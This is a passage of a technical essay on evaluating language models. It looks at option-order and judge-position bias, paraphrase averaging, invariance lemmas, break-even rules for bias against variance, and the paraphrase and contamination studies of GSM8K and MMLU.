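Position can still strongly affect a model's choices when the model has little other information. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave three models the answer options of 400 legal questions without the content of the questions, to measure how often the options alone reveal the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the last option 45% of the time and the first 8% of the time. Its accuracy was 12% with the right answer at A and 65% with it at D. Yet for all three models, the mean over the four positions was within 2.2 points of the score in the printed order. As with llama-30B, a model can have large position effects but a small wording bias.

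For the same reason, comparing a test's score before and after one shuffle is a poor way to look for position bias. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, shuffled the options of the US law school admission test for eight reasoning models and found no meaningful effect on performance. Ku's analysis included McNemar's test, which checks whether the questions a model got right in only one of the two versions are split evenly between them. If the answer key is balanced, the split should be even no matter how strongly the model favours a letter. The total number of such questions is more informative, because it shows how often the order decided the result.

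High accuracy also limits how many questions a model can get right in only one of two versions. Each such question contributes one wrong answer, so they can make up at most 4% of the questions for a model with 98% average accuracy. Five of Ku's models scored at least 97% on the larger set of 1,037 questions. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites Tamba's test of four commercial models, in which position bias was detectable only where accuracy was roughly between 60% and 95%. Ku's result is reassuring for anyone using the LSAT, but it is weaker evidence about benchmarks that are hard for these models.

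### Swapping the responses shown to a judge

Many evaluations use a language model as a judge to pick the better of two responses to the same request. The judge's own score is usually its rate of agreement with human verdicts. As before, swapping the responses generates the two-element group. The swap doesn't change which response is better, so it preserves the answer.

Distributional invariance under swapping the two responses in a pair depends on how they were ordered. RewardBench, a test for judges, does not satisfy this condition as published because it puts the correct response first in every pair. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, therefore randomised the order within each pair before using the benchmark, so their version does satisfy it.

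In the same study, 21 models judged each pair in MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons with expert human verdicts, in both orders. Position bias, measured as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts for the first response, ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Newer models were not always less biased. Claude Opus 4.6 had a bias of 0.4 points, but GPT-5.4 had 8.3 and DeepSeek V3.2 had 9.4. Repeating the same prompt does not reveal this bias. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored above 0.95 for agreement with themselves on repeated runs, despite position biases of 19.2 and 12.5 points.

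Like accuracy by position, this measure can miss inconsistency, because opposite leanings cancel. The *flip rate*, the share of pairs on which swapping changes the verdict, does not have this problem. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), the model leaned towards the second statement by 3.6 points in one political science study and had almost no net lean in another, but the flip rates were 8.8% and 8.5%. Resending 493 requests verbatim changed only 1.4% of the winners, so decoding noise explains only a small part of the flips.

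Flip rates are much higher on some tasks. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) asked four judges to choose between two summaries, with no ties allowed, on 1,200 pairs each. The flip rate was 24% for GPT-OSS-120b and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. A judge choosing at random would flip on 50% of pairs. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) used a different test, and the rate ranged from 12–15% for MiniMax's models to 32% for Qwen3-1.7B. More accurate judges flipped less, partly because every flip includes a wrong verdict.

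An older experiment shows why the published order needs checking. In *The Order Effect*, Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025) reversed 1,958 pairs of answers from WebGPT, a dataset of human preferences. GPT-4o mini's F1, a measure of accuracy that combines precision and recall, fell from 0.56 to 0.51 without examples in the prompt and from 0.55 to 0.48 with them. They attribute the drops to the model's sensitivity to order. But if the published order were random, sensitivity alone should not lower the overall score, because the reversed pairs would be equally hard on average, even for a judge that always picked the first answer. The smaller drop might be chance, but the larger one suggests that the published order itself helped the model.

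### Other lists

The order of worked examples in a prompt should not affect the right answer either. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten sets of examples in ten random orders each, mostly on small open models. Accuracy varied across orders with a standard deviation of 2.0 points, nearly as much as the 2.3 points across sets of examples. An evaluator who draws the order at random can average over it under the lemma's conditions.

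Deliberately awkward orders have much larger effects. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave fifteen models 2,000 short texts at a time, 1,100 with one label and 900 with another, and asked which label was more common. No reordering can change the answer. Yet for every model, accuracy differed by at least 40 points between the best and worst of seven arrangements, and for GPT-5.4 nano the gap was 70 points. Most of the arrangements grouped the texts by label, for example by putting the whole majority in the middle, which a random shuffle would almost never do. Each arrangement except the random one also had at most 30 runs per model. The experiment shows that models can fail badly at a task with an exact symmetry, but its results can't be used to estimate the variance over random orders.

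### Names and layout

Variable renamings form a group only if they permute the names. Replacing x with y turns x + y = 3 into y + y = 3, and the original equation can't be recovered from the result. Swapping x and y throughout, including in the answer, is reversible. Letters with fixed meanings, such as i for the square root of −1, must keep their names.

Swapping the names Alice and Bob in a puzzle about apples doesn't change the problem if the pronouns are changed to match. The swap does change the answer if the question asks whose name comes first in the alphabet, and it may change the answer to a medical question where the name is the only clue to the patient's sex. Distributional invariance also fails whenever authors follow naming conventions. Mathematicians usually write n for a whole number and x for an unknown quantity, so a benchmark with those letters swapped would look odd. But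 if a program fills in names at random from a list, swapping names on that list is an exact symmetry.

Layout changes work similarly. Suppose an evaluator can put any question into any of five layouts. The rule "move to the next layout, and from the last to the first" generates a group of five changes. Most layouts don't change the answer, but putting everything in lower case turns "US" into "us", and removing indentation can break a Python program. Neither of these changes is reversible. Even if all five layouts preserve the answer, distributional invariance fails if the benchmark always uses the first.

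### Why paraphrasing is not a group

Paraphrasing has no exact inverse. If a rewriting program turns both "physician" and "doctor" into "doctor", the original word can't be recovered from the result. Paraphrasing the result again produces a third wording more often than it restores the original.

Repeated paraphrasing can also change the meaning a little at a time:

1. Most patients recovered after taking the drug.
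2. The majority of patients who took the drug got better.
3. Patients who took the drug generally improved.
4. The drug generally helps patients.

Each sentence is a fair paraphrase of the one before it, but the last makes a causal claim that the first does not. An evaluator who checks each version only against the previous one would miss the drift. If the set included paraphrases reached by any number of steps, chaining them would never lead outside it, as a group requires. But the set would then include wordings with a different right answer.

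The average over paraphrases also depends on which wording the evaluator starts from. Suppose a question has four wordings in a row, on which the model scores 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and a paraphraser can only reach the wordings next to the current one. Averaging each wording with its neighbours gives 0.90, 0.77, 0.50 or 0.35, depending on which wording the benchmark published. Averaging over all option orders gives the same result from any starting order.

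Fixing a list of wordings for each item in advance solves part of the problem. Cycling through the list generates a group, as it does for layouts, so each item has a single average. *ReForm-Eval* (2023), an early benchmark for models that read images, did something close to this. It used more than five instruction templates for each task, tested each item several times with different templates and shuffled options, and averaged the results. But a fixed list doesn't guarantee distributional invariance if the published wording was written first and the others came from a paraphraser. Developers of a new benchmark could produce all the wordings in the same way and choose the "original" at random.

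### What survives without a group

Chen and colleagues, whose invariance lemma assumes a group, also consider changes that have no inverse, such as cropping an image. They find that most of the lemma still holds if distributional invariance does. Let T be a change drawn at random from any set, and let f̄(x) now be the mean of f(Tx) over that draw. If TX has the same distribution as X for every T in the set, then f(TX) has the same mean and variance as f(X). The variance splits as before into the variance of f̄(X) and the average variance between forms of an item, and no step uses an inverse. Averaging therefore leaves the mean unchanged and cannot raise the variance. The result for convex measures of error also holds. By the same reasoning, an evaluator can choose any small subset of the 24 option orders by hand and average over it.

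Without inverses, items no longer fall into separate sets of equivalent forms (orbits), so f̄ can take different values on two wordings of one question. This means f̄ is no longer the conditional expectation of the score given the orbit, which breaks the link to the Rao-Blackwell theorem. Equal weights are also no longer guaranteed to be best. For example, if two of three paraphrases are nearly identical, equal weighting counts that wording almost twice.

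Paraphrasing gains little from this result, which removes the need for a group but still requires distributional invariance.

### Checks before averaging

The answer key is the easiest thing to check, since it requires no calls to a model. If the key is random, each letter should be the correct answer to about 25 of 100 four-option questions, with a standard deviation of 4.3. Thirty As would be unremarkable, but 45 would suggest that the key isn't random. It is also worth repeating the count within each subject and difficulty level, and checking whether numerical options are listed in order.

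The evaluator should next measure accuracy with the right answer in each slot in turn, and count the questions whose result changes. If the questions have no right answer, the evaluator can instead check how often the model chooses each slot. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) randomised the order of five options on every run and tested whether each model's choices were spread evenly over the slots. In one set of scenarios, Claude chose the first slot 22.1% of the time, where an even split would give 20%. With 29,580 answers, even that small difference was highly statistically significant, so the size of the effect matters more than the p-value.

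Finally, the evaluator can test whether the average depends on the starting wording. For option orders, comparing the prompts is enough. For example, the evaluator might make four versions of the latch question by swapping the right answer with the option in each slot. Repeating the swaps from the version with the right answer at A gives a different set of four, because the swaps change the order of the wrong options. If the wrong options instead keep their relative order, all four starting points give the same set.

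To check paraphrases, the evaluator has to run the model. One way is to paraphrase each question, run one of the results through the same paraphraser, and compare the model's average scores on the two sets of paraphrases. Scores on individual questions will differ by chance, but a consistent difference over the whole benchmark means that the average depends on the starting wording.

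## What happens to the estimate when invariance is only approximate?

Most prompt changes break distributional invariance at least slightly. Averaging then shifts the expected score by the wording bias b, though it usually still reduces the variance. If an evaluator wants the score in the original wording, whether the lower variance justifies the bias depends largely on how many items the benchmark has.

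### An uneven answer key

The two-option example shows the problem after one alteration. As before, the model solves 60% of items in both orders, 30% only when the right answer comes first and 10% only when it comes second. But now the editors have put the right answer first in 80% of the items of each kind, instead of half. The model's expected score in the original wording becomes

0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.86.

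The average over both orders doesn't depend on which order the editors chose, so its mean is still 0.80 and its variance is still 0.06. The wording bias is 0.80 − 0.86 = −0.06. The variance in the original wording falls from 0.16 to 0.86 × 0.14 = 0.1204, because right-or-wrong scores vary less as accuracy approaches 100%. Averaging now reduces the variance per item by 0.0604, compared with 0.10 when the key was even.

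### How far the mean can move

Chen and colleagues extend their invariance lemma to cases like this one. They measure the departure from invariance with the *Wasserstein-1 distance* between two distributions. If you picture each distribution as a heap of sand along a number line, this is the smallest average distance the sand must move to turn one heap into the other.

Right-or-wrong scores are all 0 or 1. In the example, swapping the options of every item lowers accuracy from 0.86 to 0.74. Turning one score distribution into the other requires moving 0.12 of the probability from 1 to 0, so the distance between them is 0.12. Let W be the mean of this distance over all the changes in the group, including "no change". Here W = (0 + 0.12)/2 = 0.06.

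For a single numerical score, the approximate invariance lemma of Chen and colleagues has three parts.

1. The means of f̄(X) and f(X) differ by at most W.
2. The variance of f̄(X) equals Var f(GX) − σ_W², where G is a random change. It differs from Var f(X) − σ_W² by at most 4MW, where M is the largest absolute value the score can take.
3. Let φ be a convex function that changes by at most L per unit of score. Averaging can raise the mean of φ by at most LW.

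When W is zero, these reduce to the results for exact invariance. Part 1 follows from the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem. The intuition from the heaps of sand is that moving sand an average distance of W cannot shift its centre of mass by more than W.

For right-or-wrong scores, the distance for a change g is the absolute difference between accuracy with g and accuracy in the original wording. W is the average of these absolute differences, and b is the average of the signed differences. The two are equal in size when all the nonzero differences have the same sign, as in the two-option example, where only one difference is nonzero. Otherwise the differences partly cancel, and the bias is smaller than the bound.

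The MMLU results for llama-30B show how much they can cancel. Moving every right answer to A, B, C or D changed the published score of 53.1 by +15.1, +1.0, −3.0 and −11.9 points, respectively. The average absolute gap is about 7.8 points, so the lemma allows a bias of up to 7.8. The signed average is only 0.3. (These four changes do not form a group, since moving every answer to A erases where it was before, but part 1 doesn't require one.)

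The bound can be looser still when f(x) is a probability. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each original question correctly, and rewording makes it certain to succeed on half of them and certain to fail on the rest. The mean stays at 0.5, so there is no bias. But f(x) changes by 0.5 on every question, so the distance between its distributions before and after rewording is 0.5.

The lemma compares distributions of scores, so W has to be measured separately for each model. Results about training usually compare distributions of inputs. Bouyahia and colleagues, for example, bound a trained model's error partly by the divergence between the original and transformed data. Such a measure covers every model at once, but it is hard to apply to prompts because paraphrases can be easy to tell apart from the original questions even if a particular model scores equally well on both. Chen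 and colleagues' own training bound multiplies the distance between inputs by the fastest rate at which the loss can change. With text, changing one word can turn a right answer into a wrong one, so that rate may be too large for the bound to be useful.

### The break-even rule

For a benchmark score, an exact comparison is simpler than the lemma. Take n independently drawn items and the original-wording target. The mean score in the original wording is unbiased, so its mean squared error is Var f(X)/n. The mean of the orbit averages has a squared bias of b² and a variance of Var f̄(X)/n. Averaging therefore has the lower error only if

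b² < (Var f(X) − Var f̄(X))/n.

In the example, averaging has the lower mean squared error when 0.0036 < 0.0604/n, which holds for up to 16 items. From 17 items on, averaging does worse than asking each question once as published. With 100 items, the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is 3.5 points for the original wording and 6.5 for the average. With 1,000 items, the errors are 1.1 and 6.0 points.

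Adding items reduces the variance but not the bias, so larger benchmarks tolerate less bias. The table shows the break-even bias when averaging reduces the per-item variance by 0.04.

| Number of items | Break-even bias, in points |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 |
| 400 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 |
| 14,042 (the size of MMLU) | 0.2 |

An evaluator who doesn't know how the variance splits can still use a cruder version of the rule. Averaging can't remove more than the whole variance, so the break-even bias is at most √(Var f(X)/n), the standard error of the original-wording score. If the bias is larger than that, averaging increases the mean squared error.

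Real paraphrases can fail this cruder test by a wide margin. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared original and average accuracy for 13 models. On 989 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, GPT-4.1 scored 94.0% in the original wording and 89.7% averaged over wordings. That gap of 4.3 points is far larger than the ordinary standard error of about 0.8, so averaging makes the estimate of the original-wording score worse. On 1,129 short factual questions from SimpleQA, the same model's gap was 0.9 points, and the ordinary standard error is about 1.4. If 0.9 is the true bias, averaging improves the estimate there only if it removes at least 39% of the variance.

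The bias in a comparison of two models is the difference between their individual biases. Averaging lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score on GSM8K by 5.3 points, one point more than it lowered GPT-4.1's. The gap between them therefore changed by only one point, from a 0.9-point lead for GPT-4.1-mini to a 0.1-point lead for GPT-4.1. The break-even rule still applies, with f as the difference between the two models' scores.

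All of this applies to scores estimated for a population of items. On a fixed list of items, a model without decoding noise has an exact score on the original wording, so averaging over reformulations has no error to reduce.

### A bias of break-even size is hard to detect

Near the break-even point, running both versions and testing whether the scores differ is a poor way to apply the rule.

The natural estimate of b is the mean of f̄(X) − f(X) over the items, and its standard error is √(Var(f̄(X) − f(X))/n). When invariance nearly holds, the variance in this formula and the variance that averaging removes are both close to σ_W². The break-even bias is therefore about the same size as the standard error of the estimate of b.

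A two-sided test at the 5% level detects a bias of one standard error only about 17% of the time, so an evaluator who finds no significant difference between the two scores hasn't shown that averaging is safe. To detect that bias 80% of the time, the evaluator would need nearly eight times as many items, and on a benchmark of that size a much smaller bias would be enough to make averaging worse than not averaging.

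In the uneven-key example, the true bias is 6 points, and the standard error of its estimate is 7.5 points at 17 items. At 100 items the standard error falls to 3.1 points, so the bias will often be detectable, but by then averaging is clearly worse. Knowing how the editors ordered the options would be more useful than either test.

### Why the general bound is so loose

Chen and colleagues also bound the change in mean squared error for any estimator, which could be a benchmark score or something more complicated. Let V be the variance of the estimate over random changes, averaged over datasets. The error after averaging, minus the error before, lies between −V − Δ and −V + Δ, where

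Δ = W × (W + 2|β| + 4M).

Here β is the bias of the estimator before averaging, and W and M now refer to the whole estimate instead of one item's score. Chen and colleagues interpret Δ as the penalty for inexact invariance. Δ is small if the changes barely affect the distribution of the estimate, the original estimator has little bias, and the estimate cannot take large values.

For the mean score in the uneven-key example, β is 0, M is 1 and W is again 0.06. With 100 items, V is 0.10/100 = 0.001 and Δ is 0.06 × 4.06, about 0.244. By this bound, averaging changes the mean squared error by between −0.245 and +0.243, and the actual change is +0.003.

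This bound is too wide to help an evaluator decide. It guarantees an improvement only if Δ is less than V, which here requires W to be below 0.025 points. Under the exact rule, the bias can be as large as about 2.5 points, a hundred times that limit.

Most of the slack comes from the term 4M. It bounds the change in variance but does not depend on the number of items, even though the variance of a mean shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Applying part 2 of the lemma to a single item and dividing by n replaces Δ with W² + 4MW/n, which is 0.006 in the example, about a fortieth of the original value.

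Chen and colleagues suggest standardising the quantity to keep M small. Subtracting 0.5 from every score and from the target leaves the errors unchanged and halves M, which lowers the allowance to 0.0048. The upper limit on the change in mean squared error is then 0.0038, close to the true 0.0030. But the limit is still loose because M can't go below 0.5 for a score that runs from 0 to 1, while the errors that matter are a few hundredths. Using absolute gaps in W loosens it further, which matters for data like llama-30B's.

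The general result is still correct, but its bound is loose here because it also has to cover estimators that aren't averages of independent items. Part 3 of the lemma gives a much tighter bound for absolute error, for which L is 1. In the example, averaging can raise the mean absolute error by at most 6 points under this bound, and the actual increase approaches 6 points as the benchmark grows.

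### Narrower intervals around a different number

A smaller variance also gives a narrower confidence interval, which can make a biased estimate look more trustworthy. Huang, Orbanz and Austern (2022), in *Data Augmentation in the Underparameterized and Overparameterized Regimes*, work out the exact effect for averages of randomly transformed data. In the notation used here, asking k random forms of each of n items gives an interval as narrow as asking

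n × Var f(X) / (σ_B² + σ_W²/k)

items in their original wording. With an uneven key and many forms per item, the ratio is 0.1204/0.06, so 100 items give an interval as narrow as about 200 would.

The interval Huang and colleagues describe is for the mean of the transformed data, so it is valid for the average score across wordings. With 100 items, it extends about 4.8 points either side of an estimate centred on 0.80. A nominal 95% interval then contains the original-wording score of 0.86 only about 30% of the time, and with 1,000 items it almost never does.

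### Giving the reformulations less weight

Equal weights on the two orders give the lowest variance when invariance is exact. If invariance is only approximate, any weight on the swapped order biases the estimate of the original-wording score, so an evaluator who wants that score can do better with unequal weights.

Consider the estimate f + w(f̄ − f), which is the original score when w is 0 and the full average when w is 1. Its bias is wb. Minimising its mean squared error over n items gives

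w = Cov(f, f − f̄) / (Var(f − f̄) + nb²).

With an uneven key, the covariance is 0.0784 and the variance of the difference is 0.0964. The next table gives typical errors, in points, for the original-wording target. With two orders, the swapped order has weight w/2.

| Items | Original order only | Equal weights | Best weights | Best weight on the swapped order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.0 | 9.8 | 8.6 | 30% |
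| 17 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 6.9 | 25% |
| 100 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 1.1 | 1% |

At 17 items, where the two simple methods tie, weights of 75% and 25% do clearly better than either. By 100 items, weighting helps little. The evaluator has to know b to find the best weight, and estimating b from the same small set of items would cancel some of the benefit.

Re and colleagues fitted a coefficient of this kind when they reran the KL divergence experiment. The standard deviation of single-sample estimates was 2.05 with the full correction and 1.90 with the fitted coefficient. Their correction had a mean of zero, so scaling it affected only the variance. For a benchmark with a wording bias, the correction has mean b, and the best coefficient falls towards zero as items are added.

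Bouyahia and colleagues describe a similar compromise in training. Stronger transformations of the training data do more to stop the model from memorising individual examples, but they also move the data further from the original distribution and add bias, so moderate ones work best.

### When averaging raises the variance

Averaging has at least reduced the variance in the cases so far, but without distributional invariance it can increase the variance. This happened in the earlier example of a model that solved every item in the published order but only half of them in the other order.

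Averaging can increase the variance even when the model makes some errors on the original wording. Suppose each item has one reformulation, and the model solves 80% of items in both forms, 18% only in the original and 2% only in the reformulation. Its accuracy on the original wording is 98%, with a per-item variance of 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196. Its orbit average is 1 on 80% of items and 0.5 on the rest, which gives a mean of 0.90 and a variance of 0.04. Averaging therefore roughly doubles the variance and introduces a bias of −8 points, so it gives a worse estimate of original-wording accuracy at every benchmark size.

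For right-or-wrong scores there is a simple condition. Let p be the accuracy in the original wording and q the average accuracy over all forms. The variance of f̄ is q(1 − q) − σ_W², so averaging raises the variance if

q(1 − q) − p(1 − p) > σ_W².

The left side is positive when the average accuracy is closer to 50% than the original accuracy is. In the last example, it is 0.09 − 0.0196 = 0.0704, and σ_W² is 0.05. For models that score well above 50%, a fall in accuracy therefore offsets part of the variance reduction from averaging. Accuracy usually does fall. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that very few models did better on paraphrases.

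Re and colleagues use a condition that applies to scores of any kind. Replacing f with f̄ reduces the variance only if the covariance of f with f − f̄ is more than half the variance of f − f̄. If f is constant, the covariance is zero, so averaging increases the variance unless f̄ is also constant. This happens in their two-token counterexample, where the ordinary estimate never varies.

Averaging over several forms per item can lower the variance even when the transformed data vary more than the originals. With the uneven key, putting each item in a random order raises the variance from 0.1204 to 0.16, but averaging two random draws per item lowers it to 0.11. Huang and colleagues therefore go too far when they say in their introduction that averaging lowers the variance if, and only if, the transformed data vary no more than the originals. In their detailed result, they claim only the "if"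 direction, which is correct.

Lyle and colleagues conclude that training on transformed data and averaging a model's outputs over transformations are each better than doing neither. Their theorems assume exact invariance. Without it, an evaluator who wants the score on the original wording may do best to test only that wording.

### Which score is biased?

An advocate of averaging can reply that the choice of target unfairly favors the original wording. If the evaluator instead wants the model's expected score when each item's wording is drawn at random from the stated set, the average over all those wordings is unbiased. The score on the original wording is then the biased estimate, and in the uneven-key example it is 6 points too high.

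For the average-wording target, the ranking reverses. With 100 items, averaging over both orders has a typical error of 2.4 points, compared with 6.9 for using the original order. Asking each item once, in a randomly chosen order, is also unbiased. It has a typical error of 4.0 points and needs no more queries than the test as published. The original wording can have a smaller error than averaging only when its variance is lower and the benchmark is tiny, which means three items or fewer for the model that scores 98%.

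This reply is correct, and for option order I think most evaluators should accept it. A score should not depend on the editors' habit of listing the right answer first. More generally, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* argues that people report benchmark scores because they expect the scores to generalise beyond the items tested. It would be odd to want scores that generalise to new questions, but only when the same editors phrase them.

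The argument is weaker for paraphrases, which may be no closer to what users type than the original was. If a rewriting program makes questions longer and more formal, the average score measures performance on long, formal questions. It is then unbiased by definition, but that is little evidence of how the model performs in use.

NIST lets evaluators choose the measure according to their goals and asks them to define it explicitly. The original-wording target suits anyone reproducing a published result or adding a model to a leaderboard whose other entries used the original wording. The average-wording target suits a developer who wants to predict performance on varied requests and has reformulations that resemble those requests. It is best to choose the target before running the test, because an evaluator who has seen both scores can find a reason to report the higher one.

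## What biases the average in real benchmarks?

The average over reformulations can differ from the score on the original wording because the new wordings are harder for the model, because they are faulty, because the scoring program parses the answers to them incorrectly, or because the evaluator picked them because models fail on them. If the new wordings are only harder, the average is a biased estimate of the original-wording score, but not of how the model does on varied wordings, which is what most people who average want to know. Faulty questions and faulty scoring bias both estimates.

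### Scores on paraphrased questions

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, RACE and SciQ. They tested 34 models on the originals and the 264,761 paraphrases, without changing the answer options or their order. To see whether the published wording was typical, they built 1,000 versions of each benchmark by randomly picking one of the six forms of each question, and compared each model's score on the original benchmark with its scores on these versions.

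The published wording was usually easier. On MMLU, 28 models did worse on the reworded versions, five did about the same and one did better. Across all models and benchmarks, accuracy averaged 54% on both the first and fifth paraphrases of each question. The same models averaged just under 59% on the originals, so rewording lowered their accuracy by roughly 4 or 5 points, though the two averages cover slightly different sets of questions. Six of the weakest models scored about 24% on everything, as if they always picked the same option. Rewording can't lower the score of a model like that, so the other 28 must have lost a little more than the average.

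Rankings changed less, with Kendall's tau (1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones) above 0.9 on every benchmark. This is weaker evidence of stable rankings than it seems, because the models' scores ranged from 24% to 87% and most pairs were too far apart for a 5-point shift to reorder them. A tau of 0.9 also means that about one pair in twenty changes places.

The study's weak point is that Lunardi and colleagues relied on the models' own behaviour to check that the paraphrases kept their meaning. The number of different answers a model gave to a question rose steadily as the researchers added paraphrases, and adding them in reverse order made little difference. But adding a paraphrase can never reduce that number, however good or bad the paraphrase is. Equal accuracy on the first and fifth paraphrases is also weak evidence, because two equally flawed paraphrases would pass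 that test. Lunardi and colleagues leave checks by people to future work.

The paraphrasing instructions for GPT-4o mini could also introduce bias, because they asked it to complete any sentence fragment "in a natural way". HellaSwag questions are unfinished passages, and the task is to choose how each one continues, so a paraphraser that finishes the passage first has changed the question.

### Memory, brittleness or worse questions

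Lunardi and colleagues suspect that models have partly memorised the published questions. Rewording the questions lowered the scores of more models on older benchmarks, which have had longer to leak into training data. But the correlation was only −0.33, and with six benchmarks it would have to exceed about 0.81 in size to be significant at the 5% level.

Other researchers assume that a drop in accuracy on reworded questions means memorisation. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compares six models on original, paraphrased and indirectly worded MMLU questions, on the premise that "a purely reasoning-based model would show zero drop". *SPENCE* (2026) ranks paraphrases of database queries by how much their syntax differs from the original, and treats falling accuracy as a possible sign of memorisation. But the paraphrases that differ most are probably the most likely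 to be awkward or wrong, and a model that had never seen the benchmark would struggle with those too.

Models without that exposure can show a large drop. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, cite a reanalysis by Xiao and Cheng in which clean models scored about 21 points lower on paraphrases of HellaSwag than on the originals.

Brittleness alone doesn't explain a drop in the average either. If a model's success depends haphazardly on wording, rewording will make it fail some questions it used to solve and solve some it used to fail. This adds to the within-orbit variance but doesn't change the mean. Faghih and colleagues looked at the GSM8K questions each model had failed in the original wording and found that the median model solved 28% of them in most of their wordings. Brittleness lowers the average only if the new wordings are systematically harder to read than the old ones, which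 is hard to distinguish from their being worse questions.

A better way to separate the explanations is to keep the model the same and change the paraphrases. Several studies tested the same models on GSM8K with different sets of paraphrases, and the table gives the models' accuracy in percent.

| Models | Paraphrases | Original wording | Reworded | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six Qwen3 models | Faghih and colleagues, earlier set | 86.4 | 81.0 | −5.4 |
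| Six Qwen3 models | Faghih and colleagues, later set | 89.6 | 87.5 | −2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Faghih and colleagues, earlier set | 91.0 | 84.8 | −6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Opoku and Banahene | 93.0 | 93.8 | +0.8 |

GPT-4.1-mini wrote both of Faghih and colleagues' sets of paraphrases. It also judged whether the paraphrases in the earlier set were equivalent to the originals, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini judged the later set. For both sets, a smaller program then checked that each original and its paraphrase implied each other. For the last row, a language model drafted two new versions of each of 200 questions, and a script checked that every number was still there. With 200 questions, the uncertainty is roughly 3 points either way, too little to explain a difference of 7.

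A model's memory of the original questions should not depend on which paraphrases it is tested on. The table therefore suggests that much of the drop on GSM8K comes from the paraphrases themselves, unless the later sets also stayed closer to the original wording. Something else also changed between the two studies by Faghih and colleagues, since the Qwen3 models' scores on the original questions rose by 3 points. On MMLU with the stricter checks, the same six models scored an average of 0.6 points higher on the paraphrases than on the original wording.

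Opoku and Banahene also tried to separate the two causes. They wrote 60 mathematics and 40 science questions that had never been public, and reworded them as they had the benchmark questions. No model can have memorised these questions, so any drop in score on them reflects the ordinary effect of rewording. Five open models showed no clear advantage on the published wording of either GSM8K or ARC-Challenge, with differences between −2.5 and +4.5 points. On the private questions, nine of the ten differences were within 3.3 points of zero.

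The audit was too small to rule out moderate memorisation. In simulations, its full decision rule detected a planted 10-point advantage only 5% of the time on GSM8K and 11% on ARC. The audit is better evidence that careful rewording need not lower scores by 5 points.

### Memorised answers survive rewording

Memorisation inflates scores, and averaging over paraphrases removes little of the inflation. Opoku and Banahene trained four small models from different families on 100 GSM8K questions in their original wording, mixed with other material. They repeated the training four times per model. Relative to 100 questions left out of the training, accuracy rose by 25 points on the original wordings and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen.

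An estimated 76% of the gain from leaked wordings carries over to paraphrases (95% interval 50% to 113%), so comparing original and reworded scores would show only the remaining 6 points. StableLM-2-1.6B gained 18 points on the leaked wordings and 21 on the paraphrases, so this comparison would have made it look less contaminated than a model that had never seen the leaked wordings.

Memorisation can be even harder to detect in multiple-choice benchmarks when only the questions are rewritten. On ARC, Opoku and Banahene trained the same StableLM model on questions paired with the text of the right answer. It gained 49 points on the original questions and 51 on rewritten questions with unchanged options, because the memorised answer was still among the options. When they rewrote the options too, the gain fell to 24 points. Lunardi and colleagues kept the options word for word in all their paraphrases,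 so memorisation is a less likely explanation for the drop they found.

These were deliberate, concentrated leaks into models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and the share that carries over could differ for a large model whose pretraining data includes the benchmark. But an evaluator worried about leaks needs new questions more than new wordings. Opoku and Banahene point to GSM1k, a set of new problems in the style of GSM8K, on which some model families scored up to 8% lower than on GSM8K and others scored about the same.

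### Reworded questions that no longer match the answer key

Suppose a share ε of the forms in an average no longer match the answer key. Let a be the model's accuracy on the sound forms and c its accuracy, by the old key, on the faulty ones. The average is (1 − ε)a + εc, so the faulty forms add a bias of

−ε(a − c).

If a reformulation changes the right answer to a free-form question, c is close to zero and the bias is about −εa. With four options, a model that gets the changed question wrong can still pick the old key's answer. If it answers the changed question correctly with the same probability a, and otherwise picks evenly among the other three options, then c = (1 − a)/3. With 10% faulty forms, a model with 90% accuracy loses 8.7 points, while a model with 50% accuracy loses 3.3. More accurate models lose more because they more often give the right answer to the changed question, which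 doesn't match the old key.

A fault rate of 10% is realistic for unchecked paraphrases. Mizrahi and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo write about 5,000 paraphrases of task instructions. An annotator read all of them and judged 90.0% correct for LMENTRY and 84.5% for BIG-bench Hard, a set of difficult BIG-bench tasks. The share judged correct ranged from 78.8% to 96.0%, depending on how they prompted the paraphraser.

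People don't always agree on whether a paraphrase is correct, either. A second annotator read 375 of the instructions and agreed with the first on 95% of those for LMENTRY and 92% of those for BIG-bench Hard. Since most paraphrases were fine, much of that agreement would be expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.77 for LMENTRY but only 0.49 for BIG-bench Hard.

Mizrahi and colleagues removed the faulty instructions before testing any models. Skipping this check is riskier for instructions than for questions, because one faulty instruction distorts the results on every question it is used with.

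Newer models write and check paraphrases better. For the later of the two sets in the table above, human annotators disagreed with the automatic checks on only 2.3% of the GSM8K pairs. This is only a rough guide to the share of faulty paraphrases. If 2.3% were faulty and scored zero, they would lower the Qwen3 models' scores by about 2 points, which is as large as the whole drop in the table. The close match is partly luck, since an annotator can be wrong and a clumsy paraphrase often keeps the original answer. Still, even a 2% fault rate is too high to ignore when the drop is 2 points.

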